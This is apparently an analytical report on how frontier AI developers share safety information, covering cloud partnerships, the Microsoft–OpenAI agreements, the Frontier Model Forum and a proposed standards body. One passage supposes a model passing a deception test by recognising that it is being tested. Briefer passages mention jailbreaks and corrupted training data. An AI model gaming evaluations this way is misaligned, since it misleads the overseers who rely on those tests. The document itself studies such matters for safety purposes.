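Now suppose A has a new idea worth *v*. If it keeps quiet, it earns *v*. If it tells B, it loses the advantage among contested customers and earns only (1 − θ)v from this idea, but it can expect more ideas to follow. The next is worth βv and arrives with probability p, the one after is worth β²v and arrives with probability p², and so on. Adding these up gives

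(1 − θ) · v / (1 − pβ).

This is at least as much as *v* when

pβ ≥ θ.

A therefore talks if the chance of a useful reply, multiplied by the reply's value relative to the original idea, is at least as large as the share of customers the firms compete for. If B replies usefully half the time and each idea is worth 95% as much as the one before, talking is worthwhile for the firms as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers.

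The argument depends on B needing A's idea to produce its own. If B were equally likely to have a good idea with or without A's, A would lose nothing by misleading B and would always do so. The threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated games could not deter A, because in this model B discovers the lie only after the conversation is over.

An honest conversation ends when one firm runs out of ideas. If p is one half, this happens after two ideas on average. The firms stay as willing to share as the ideas get smaller, because the advantage from hiding an idea shrinks at the same rate as the value of the replies. Neither firm knows which idea will be the last, so cooperation doesn't break down from the end backward, as it does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when both players know which round is last.

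Bringing in a third firm, C, is harder because B would have to give C everything that A and B had worked out together, in the hope of getting one more idea back. With the same p and β, and a tenth of B's customers contested with each neighbour, B talks to C only if the first conversation produced six ideas or fewer, so the best ideas tend to stay with the pair that developed them.

Frontier developers probably share many customers. If two of them competed for 80% of their business, each would need a useful reply more than 80% of the time, which is a high rate for any research conversation. The model therefore predicts that they won't share ideas that make a product cheaper or better. It predicts more sharing of safety ideas that win few customers, particularly where one company's work builds on the other's. For example, company A might devise a test for deception, company B might find that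 an AI model can pass it by recognising the test, and A might then fix the flaw. The 2025 exercise left limited room for this kind of exchange, because each company ran its own tests and they exchanged results near the end.

### When a smaller share is a reason to refuse

B gains 1 in the original illustration while A gains 8.5, and it is not obvious that B should accept. Scholars of international relations had a long dispute about the same problem between states. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states worry about a partner's larger gain because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this as a formula, which with slightly different letters is

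U = V − c(W − V).

Here U is how much the state values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and c is how much it cares about the gap between them. For B, U is 1 − 7.5c, so even a mild concern about falling behind, with c above about 0.13, would lead B to refuse.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is worst between two states and shrinks quickly as their number grows. If B refuses to deal with A while C and D cooperate, B falls behind all of them. The same applies to AI developers as long as several are close to the frontier. If two were far ahead of the rest, each would have more reason to watch the other's gains.

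Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that care only about their own gains. A partner's larger gain still matters to them if the partner can later use it against them, which happens when the partner could gain more from war than it would lose by fighting. Otherwise, the gap is not an obstacle to cooperation.

Powell's account seems the best guide for companies. In the illustration, *r* already counts what B loses when A uses B's knowledge to compete, so subtracting the gap would count that loss twice. B should instead check whether its estimate of *r* is high enough. If A could use B's knowledge to build a much better model two years later, the true *r* might be well above 0.5. Above 0.625, B would lose from the deal even with the shared safety benefit. A gap that A cannot turn into customers, staff or investment is a poor reason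 to refuse. Grieco's formula is still useful where executives care about rank for its own sake, or where investors judge a company mainly by its rank.

### Which safety knowledge helps a competitor

How much a developer gives up by disclosing safety work depends on what it discloses. A warning that attackers are disguising requests as history questions helps a competitor block the attack without helping it build a better model. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, can make the model both safer and more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues cite it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) as a technique with "capability externalities", meaning that work on safety also improves performance.

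They study cooperation between rival states, mainly the United States and China. For each of four areas of research, they ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up or get ahead, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | General capabilities | Advantage to a rival | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
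|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems, such as the computing power used in training) | Mostly unlikely to advance them | Avoidable if parties check only what all of them know | Inspectors might see a data centre's security systems | A partner could insert a hidden flaw |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and good practice) | Little risk on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct route, but parties can bend standards to their own interests |
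| Infrastructure (shared computing power and software) | Some risk, perhaps small | A large undetected advantage is less likely on a shared system | Some risk where it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, tampering with software |
| Evaluations (tests of capability and safety) | Little direct risk | Some methods also improve performance | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint testing |

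Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against cooperating in the harder areas.

Joint testing, the main form of direct cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic, is therefore one of the harder areas for cooperation. Testers try to get the best performance a model can give on a dangerous task, and the methods they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This significantly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the models and the testing systems. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided needing such access by using public models and APIs.

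These verdicts do not fully apply to companies. Two American developers can sue each other over a stolen secret or a hidden flaw, which two hostile governments generally cannot do. But they also compete for the same customers, so even modest help to a competitor can hurt the developer that gives it. The verdicts are also expert judgements about risk, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to compare the benefits of each area.

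They describe a case in which sharing with a rival made sense without any return. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries had an interest in preventing accidental escalation. In the illustration's terms, *r* was close to zero and *s* was very large.

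The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) drew on this research for its idea of "areas of mutual interest", which it defined as research and information that developers would "find it in their self-interest to share widely". It compared developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete over aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards. The 2026 edition keeps the idea and the comparison, but defines the areas as those where collaboration carries "minimal downside risks". That is a weaker claim, because a company can face almost no risk from sharing something and still have no particular reason to share it.

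Both editions apply the idea to companies as well as countries, although Bucknall and colleagues were writing about rival states. Both also list certain risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and risk-management standards as promising areas. This fits the less favourable verdict on evaluations only if developers choose the evaluations carefully. Under the four criteria, a shared set of questions about biased answers would be a good candidate, and a method for getting the most out of a model in a cyberattack would be a bad one.

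### Knowing how close a competitor is

Joint testing also tells each company how capable the other's model is, which can be harmful even if both learn the same amount. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its level of care. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

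In this model, danger increases on balance as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is level with a competitor can get ahead by being slightly less careful, and the competitor can do the same. A team with a large and visible lead can be careful without falling behind, but this effect is smaller.

Tests of public models add little to this danger because any customer can already find out how good those models are, but tests of unreleased models could add much more. Developers could reduce the danger by reporting faults but not general performance scores, although a skilled tester would still form an opinion of the model. The teams in the theoretical model have no safety knowledge to give each other, so its result is not a reason to avoid sharing a fix.

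## What happens when one developer controls the facilities or the model?

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have withdrawn from their 2025 tests with little harm to itself, because each had its own model and neither relied on the other to run its business. In other collaborations, one company depends more on the other. OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's, while all three suppliers were developing AI models themselves. A company that supplies the machines, or has a copy of its partner's model, may be able to ignore the terms of an agreement with less risk than its partner can.

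Most of these collaborations are commercial deals that have little to do with safety. They are useful here because their terms are better documented than those of safety exchanges. An American regulator has read some of the contracts, and the companies have announced the main points of others.

### What the American regulator found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, can order companies to answer questions even when it is not pursuing a particular case. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied contracts, strategy papers and other documents until September 2024. FTC staff published their findings on three partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

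The staff had to protect business secrets, so many of their findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. A clause they describe may appear in only one of the three contracts. They had little information from anyone but the five companies, and they did not judge whether the deals harmed competition or broke the law.

The three partnerships had brought in more than $20 billion of investment, by the FTC's count. In return, the developers promised to buy a large amount of cloud computing from their investors. The staff took these figures from press reports and company announcements:

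| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore goes back to the investor. Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had reportedly invested in it. One cloud company wrote in its own papers that it risked little by building machines for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

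The developers got discounts on computing power, some much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. The staff did not find out what other big customers negotiate in private, so it is unclear how unusual these prices were. OpenAI also had access to a supercomputer that Microsoft had built exclusively for it. Such access was hard to find elsewhere, and in late 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major cloud companies.

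Changing cloud companies is also slow. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through that company's cloud. A developer that has adapted its software to one of these chips must rewrite part of it before moving to another cloud.

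### Computing power in one direction, knowledge in the other

The developers received computing power, and the cloud companies gained a good deal of knowledge. In at least one partnership, the companies could exchange employees, who could join the partner's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. The cloud companies' engineers also gave the developers technical help, for example when a fault was holding up their work.

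The documents also gave the cloud companies a view of their partners' models, development methods and finances. One cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One tracked its partner's revenue weekly. At least one contract required the developer to share performance and financial data. A cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI developers would need in future, which would help it decide what to build.

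The cloud companies knew they were learning from competitors. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough to compete. A separate document mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. This looks much like the learning races described in the previous section, except that one side also owns the facilities the other uses.

Some knowledge went to the developers. At least one of them sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products. The companies also designed chips together, with Anthropic advising Amazon and OpenAI advising Microsoft. A chip designed around a developer's models should run them more cheaply, and the cloud company gets a better chip to offer its other customers.

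These partnerships fail the tests of identical terms and comparable access. Their benefits could still be balanced, since each side got something it lacked, but that balance may not last. A developer uses up its computing time and needs more, while a cloud company keeps any method it has learned. The developer may therefore have less to offer at the next negotiation, even though it will still need the machines.

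Some contracts also restricted the developer's dealings with others. At least one required the developer to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one promised advance notice of important decisions.

Formal control was more limited. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in 2024. The staff found that some cloud companies used their rights to be consulted more than others. Developers probably listen to a supplier of scarce computing power even if it has no vote.

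### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work

The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI are the best known of the three sets. The FTC staff quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement in October that set different time limits for different kinds of knowledge.

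Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These include models built after OpenAI reaches AGI, subject to unspecified safety guardrails. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which the agreement defines as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, last through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

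The definition of research excludes a model's architecture, its weights (the numerical parameters it has learned) and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these when its research rights end. Research includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, so for some years Microsoft had rights to models that no customer could buy. Anthropic received no comparable rights in the 2025 tests. However, Microsoft's rights to the technology do not mean that its staff tested those models for safety.

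Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment, which OpenAI published in the same words. The main changes were these:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Same end date, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Microsoft has rights through 2030 or until verified AGI | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
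| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Microsoft stops paying a share of revenue |
| Sale of OpenAI's models | API access through Azure only until AGI, with an exception for American national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally appear on Azure first |
| Computing power | OpenAI will buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

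The limit on research methods presumably still applies, since neither company announced a change to it, but the full contract is not public.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented the amendment as a swap in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells them. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026).

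Neither announcement mentions a licence for OpenAI to use Microsoft's models or research. In return, OpenAI gets money, computing power and customers, and since 2025 it has also had more freedom to deal with others. The October agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, limits on computing power apply. OpenAI describes these limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they are very unlikely to have restricted Microsoft at first.

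OpenAI also gave up some leverage. Before October 2025, it alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) described this power as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The October agreement gave the final decision to the expert panel and let Microsoft keep its rights to models after AGI. The April amendment made OpenAI's payments independent of technical progress. If the October terms on research still apply, a declaration of AGI would now mainly end Microsoft's access to confidential methods.

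### The joint safety board and the test in India

The two companies also set up a board specifically for safety, the Deployment Safety Board. In a statement of its safety policies, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The board was to assess what such a model could do, among other things, before the model was first released and before either company built it into a product. Microsoft says the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

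In 2022, however, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's clearance, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reports that Microsoft ran the test through its search engine, Bing, and that users did not know which model they were using. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

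Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same incident in 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that Microsoft had put the model into use in India before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this model posed a huge risk, but that she believed the companies needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

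Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam. In February 2023, after testers' complaints about the Bing chatbot came to light, Microsoft had already told Semafor that it began testing chat in India in late 2020, using earlier models. That is consistent with the later accounts, because the tests could have moved on to GPT-4 by 2022.

The companies also disagreed about the wider launch. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, but Microsoft went ahead. Microsoft could ignore this advice without breaking a rule, unlike a review that both companies had agreed to carry out before release.

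The board seems to have had no practical way to stop the test. Microsoft supplied the computers, had rights to the model and owned the search engine, so it presumably needed nothing further from OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI could complain afterwards, but there appears to be no public record that Microsoft was penalized. Equal seats on a joint board would not have changed this. The board needed control over something Microsoft could not do without, such as access to the model.

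Unequal power makes a breach easier for the stronger partner, but either partner can be in a hurry. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit that Sam Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review, and that he was not telling the truth. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the board as internal, so it may not have been the joint board. Still, if Murati is right, OpenAI's chief executive was also willing to avoid a safety review.

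One incident is also weak evidence of how often the board worked. Reviews that go as planned seldom make the news, and the India test came only about a year after the companies set up the process.

### One-way access for a security purpose

A developer may also give access to its model for a security purpose without asking for access in return. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is an example.

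Suppose a developer gives partners access to a model so that they can look for weaknesses in their own software. Both sides can benefit even though only one has shared a model. The partners can fix their software, and if they report their findings, the developer learns what its model does well or badly. This arrangement is closer to giving away a safety method than to testing each other's models.

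However, the lender has more control than either company had in 2025. It can choose who takes part and end access when it likes. The partners keep any repairs they have made, but they can't keep searching for weaknesses without the model. If new weaknesses keep appearing, the partners may come to depend on the lender much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

A partner that develops AI itself also learns how capable its competitor's model is. The lender learns nothing comparable about the partner's models unless the partner tells it. The lender may still consider this reasonable if the software in question is important enough. An attack on a large cloud service, for example, would hurt the lender too.

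### Does the weaker side have a remedy?

A company that depends on its partner has good reason to stay quiet when the partner breaks a rule. OpenAI relied on Azure as its exclusive cloud and had taken more than a year to move there, so it could not credibly have threatened to leave over a search-engine test in India. FTC staff worry more generally that long spending commitments, specialised chips and a small number of possible suppliers could keep a developer in a cloud partnership it would rather leave.

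But the stronger company also has something to lose. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by the time the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nadella later testified that he was "very worried" the staff would leave en masse. His priority, he said, was to keep services running for Microsoft's customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study likewise wrote that it might miss the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature. On this view, mutual dependence steadies a partnership because each side would lose too much by driving the other away.

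An example with invented numbers shows why both arguments can be right. Suppose that A loses 1 when B breaks a safety rule, and that if the partnership ended, A would lose 20 and B would lose 15. B need not worry that A will leave, because A would be giving up 20 to punish a loss of 1. But if B's conduct as a whole is going to make A lose 25, A would do better to leave. Its threat to do so is then believable, and B has a strong reason to offer better terms.

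Mutual dependence therefore protects the weaker side much better against very bad treatment than against a single breach. The history of Microsoft and OpenAI fits this reasonably well. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI negotiated its way out of Microsoft's right of first refusal and then out of its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. These changes affected the whole bargain, with billions of dollars at stake. The India test was much smaller, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft discouraged a response more than Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI discouraged the breach. This history doesn't prove the point, because OpenAI had also become much larger and better known in the meantime, which would have strengthened its bargaining position anyway.

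A second supplier helps the weaker side more directly. Anthropic had both Amazon and Google as suppliers, so each had to consider that Anthropic could turn to the other, at least for work that could move between their chips. OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds should have a similar effect. In the example, if A lost only 2 by leaving, instead of 20, a third breach like the first would be enough to make leaving worthwhile. B would then have to take even small breaches seriously, but a minor quarrel could also end the partnership more easily.

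## Who contributes and who benefits when many developers pool information?

A developer that shares safety information with five others depends much less on any one of them than OpenAI depended on Microsoft. It also has more trouble telling whether the others are sharing in return. One member of a group can share nothing for months while the rest keep it informed, and outsiders may never find out.

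The Frontier Model Forum is the main pool of this kind in AI. It relies on diffuse reciprocity, but it publishes almost nothing about who contributes what. Older pools in computer security and chip manufacturing left a much better record of how members behave.

### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a company had to show that it could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, had a record of safety work and was willing to contribute to the Forum's mission, according to a 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page.

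The Forum began by making sure that researchers at its member companies heard about each other's work, such as Anthropic's publications on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Its staff then spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what companies could safely tell each other. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information.

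| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model acting autonomously |

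The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including threat detection, safety tests, safety research and repairs to a company's own systems. A member that learns of a jailbreak can create artificial training examples from it to fix the weakness in its own model, but it can't use what it learns to make the model more capable in general. The two uses may be hard to separate in practice, because some safety methods also improve performance.

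Exchanges are confidential, and the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

Members do not appear to have a duty to contribute. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the arrangement to a congressional subcommittee as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". "Voluntary" could mean only that companies were free to sign, but the Forum also says the agreement enables signatories to share, which sounds more like permission than obligation. The Forum has not published the text, or any rule on how much a member must contribute or how soon it must report a serious flaw.

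### What is public about its use

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the exchange helped the Forum prepare guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that have both harmless and dangerous uses. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

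Those claims are encouraging, but the Forum is describing its own work and gives no figures. It has not published how many reports members filed, how many of the six filed any, or which repairs followed. Its description could fit the year whether all six contributed equally or two did nearly everything.

The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Elon Musk's xAI was an obvious candidate. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described it in July 2026 as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. In June, Meserole still counted six members.

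The most specific report of what members exchange concerns attempts to copy their models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can reproduce much of the existing model's ability at far lower cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that distilled their models in violation of their terms of service, according to people cited in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. It is unclear whether the other three members share or receive this data.

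Meserole argues that copying is a safety matter because a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it if the copier releases it openly. But copying also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an estimate that The Star attributes to US officials. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to share information about copying, a reason they lack for, say, a near miss in biological testing. If OpenAI tells Google about a network of fake accounts, it gives away almost nothing that Google could use to win OpenAI's customers, and both lose a competitor that was undercutting them. Successful cooperation on copying would not show that members are equally open about their own failures.

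### Why a member might hold back

Economists have asked since the early 2000s why companies would tell each other about computer break-ins. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), modelled firms that each decide how much to spend on security. When firms share information, each benefits from part of the others' spending and so spends less itself. Security can still improve, and firms can reach their old level of protection more cheaply. However, each firm would like to receive information without sharing its own, so the arrangement tends to fail unless something rewards sharing or punishes silence.

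A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose firms A and B each want 12 units of protection, each unit costs 1 to produce alone, and half of what either firm produces is useful to the other if shared.

| | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Both share | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Only B shares | 6 | 12 | 18 |

When both share, each produces 8 units itself and receives the equivalent of 4 from the other. If A stops sharing, B has to produce all 12 units itself. A then receives 6 instead of 4 and can cut its own production to 6. B is no worse off than if nobody shared, but only because sharing takes no effort in this example. If sharing takes B even a little staff time, B will stop, and both will go back to producing 12.

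The saving depends on one firm's work replacing the other's. This seems right for a list of known jailbreaks, since two teams gain little by both finding the same one. It is less convincing for harder problems, because a firm that cuts its own work also reduces its ability to use other firms' findings (its absorptive capacity). If a developer dismissed half its testers because the Forum was sending it good reports, it might soon have nobody on staff who could act on them.

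Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modelled two firms that sell competing products and set their own prices. Security attracts customers, and what one firm shares can raise demand for the other's product too, but sharing is risky because news of a firm's weaknesses might leak. In their model, security spending and sharing are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one firm does more, the other gains by doing more too.

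Gal-Or and Ghose also found that sharing security information is worth more when the two firms' products are closer substitutes, and that larger firms benefit more. In the model in an earlier section, by contrast, firms that competed for most of their customers kept their ideas to themselves. The results differ because a firm that shares a cost-cutting idea loses an advantage, whereas sharing security information in Gal-Or and Ghose's model can make customers more willing to buy from both firms.

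Whether AI developers resemble the firms in the 2003 model or the 2005 model therefore depends partly on whether customers will pay for safety. A bank choosing a model to handle its customers' accounts would probably pay for better protection against manipulation. But few customers would notice if a developer closed a gap in its biological safeguards, so a developer could more easily leave that work to others. Both models predict behaviour from assumptions about profit, though, and neither includes staff who share a warning because they worry about what will happen if they don't.

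### The American government's threat-sharing programme

Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016, is a large practical test of pooling information. The programme lets companies and public agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as the internet address of a computer that attackers are using. Participants' systems receive these indicators automatically. Companies join for free, get some legal protection for what they share, and can receive indicators without sending any.

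Nearly all participants contributed no indicators. The department's inspector general examined the programme in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act in Calendar Years 2017 and 2018* (2020). Two participants contributed indicators in 2017 and nine in 2018, when the programme had roughly 250 participants. The number of participants and the volume of indicators both rose over the same period, so those two measures alone would have made the programme look successful.

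The inspector general's second report, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), found that between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell by more than half and the volume of shared indicators fell by 93%. The volume fell mainly because one important federal agency had stopped contributing, due to security concerns about moving its data into the system. The system had relied on so few contributors that losing one removed most of the shared information.

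The 2003 model predicts this, but free-riding is probably only part of the explanation. Participants complained in the earlier period that indicators often came without enough context to act on. A security team can't tell from an internet address alone who is using it or what to do. The agency running the programme was also short of staff, and companies could get similar information from commercial services or from sharing groups in their own industries. A firm that never contributed may have been free-riding, or it may have stopped paying attention.

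The Forum has several advantages over this programme. Safety staff at six companies can know one another by name, and a member that never contributes should be easier to spot among six than among 250, unless the Forum hides who sent each report. Its members also exchange more useful material, such as a working jailbreak with an explanation, which the recipient can test the same afternoon.

The Forum's May brief warns against useless volume, which it calls "low-value noise". But with six members, the Forum is also more exposed to the loss of one. If most of its reports came from two companies and one of them fell out with the rest, the Forum would have the same trouble the government programme had. Only the Forum and its members know whether contributions are that concentrated.

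### A pool that members pay for

A group can reduce free-riding by making members pay. In 1987, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing methods at a time when Japanese companies were overtaking them. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent staff, who made up more than half of the technical workforce at SEMATECH's Texas site and typically stayed six months to two and a half years.

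The formula made contributions predictable, but small companies paid a larger share of their sales. A member with chip sales of $50 million paid the minimum contribution, equal to 2% of its sales, while a member with sales of $3 billion paid the maximum, equal to 0.5%.

SEMATECH found it easier to collect money from its members than knowledge. The members competed on how they made their chips and would not reveal their best processes to one another. SEMATECH therefore moved away from developing processes jointly and spent more on helping the companies that supplied manufacturing equipment. All the members could benefit from better machines without sharing secrets.

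This solved one problem but made free-riding worse. Members got early access to results, and at first some had priority in buying new equipment, which angered outsiders such as Cypress Semiconductor. But equipment makers want to sell to everyone, so over time chip companies that had never paid dues could buy the improved machines too, as could members that had left. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992 and Harris soon afterwards, partly because they disliked the shift towards equipment suppliers.

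In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies and estimated that the consortium led members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. They reasoned that spending would fall if SEMATECH mainly saved members from doing the same work separately, and rise if it committed them to research that would otherwise leak to competitors.

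They took this as evidence that members were avoiding duplication. They concluded that this weakened the case for government money, since companies that save by sharing have a reason to pay for the sharing themselves. The consortium later decided to stop taking federal funding after 1996, which fits their reasoning. The estimate is uncertain because the companies that joined were mostly large and may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their research spending.

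A similar cut in AI safety work would be less welcome, because two developers that test for the same danger may find different faults, whereas two chip makers that solve the same manufacturing problem have wasted money. In 2025, OpenAI's multi-turn attacks and Anthropic's simulated conversations found different weaknesses even when used on the same models. If members of a pool all relied on one set of shared tests, they could save a good deal of money but all miss the same faults.

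### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now want a body that does more than share information. They were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September 2026 for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

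The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers pay for and run much of their own regulation under government oversight. By late September the three companies had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a plan that differed from his in several ways.

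The fullest public account of that plan is in Chinese. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarises reporting by The Information, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan for SAFA, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Backs and oversees the body | No oversight at the start |
| Testing | The body tests models up to 30 days before release | SAFA supports outside testers and may also run tests |
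| Leadership | A board with a majority of independent experts | Candidates under discussion, some not yet approached |
| Coverage | All frontier models, open or closed, but not start-ups or academic systems | SAFA sets the threshold, with Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round |
| Compulsion | Voluntary at first, later a condition of sale in the US | Not disclosed |

SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify outside auditors. The working group has not settled how SAFA would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that already does some of it. Some members think that office has too few resources for the job.

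The companies originally wanted a federal role. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

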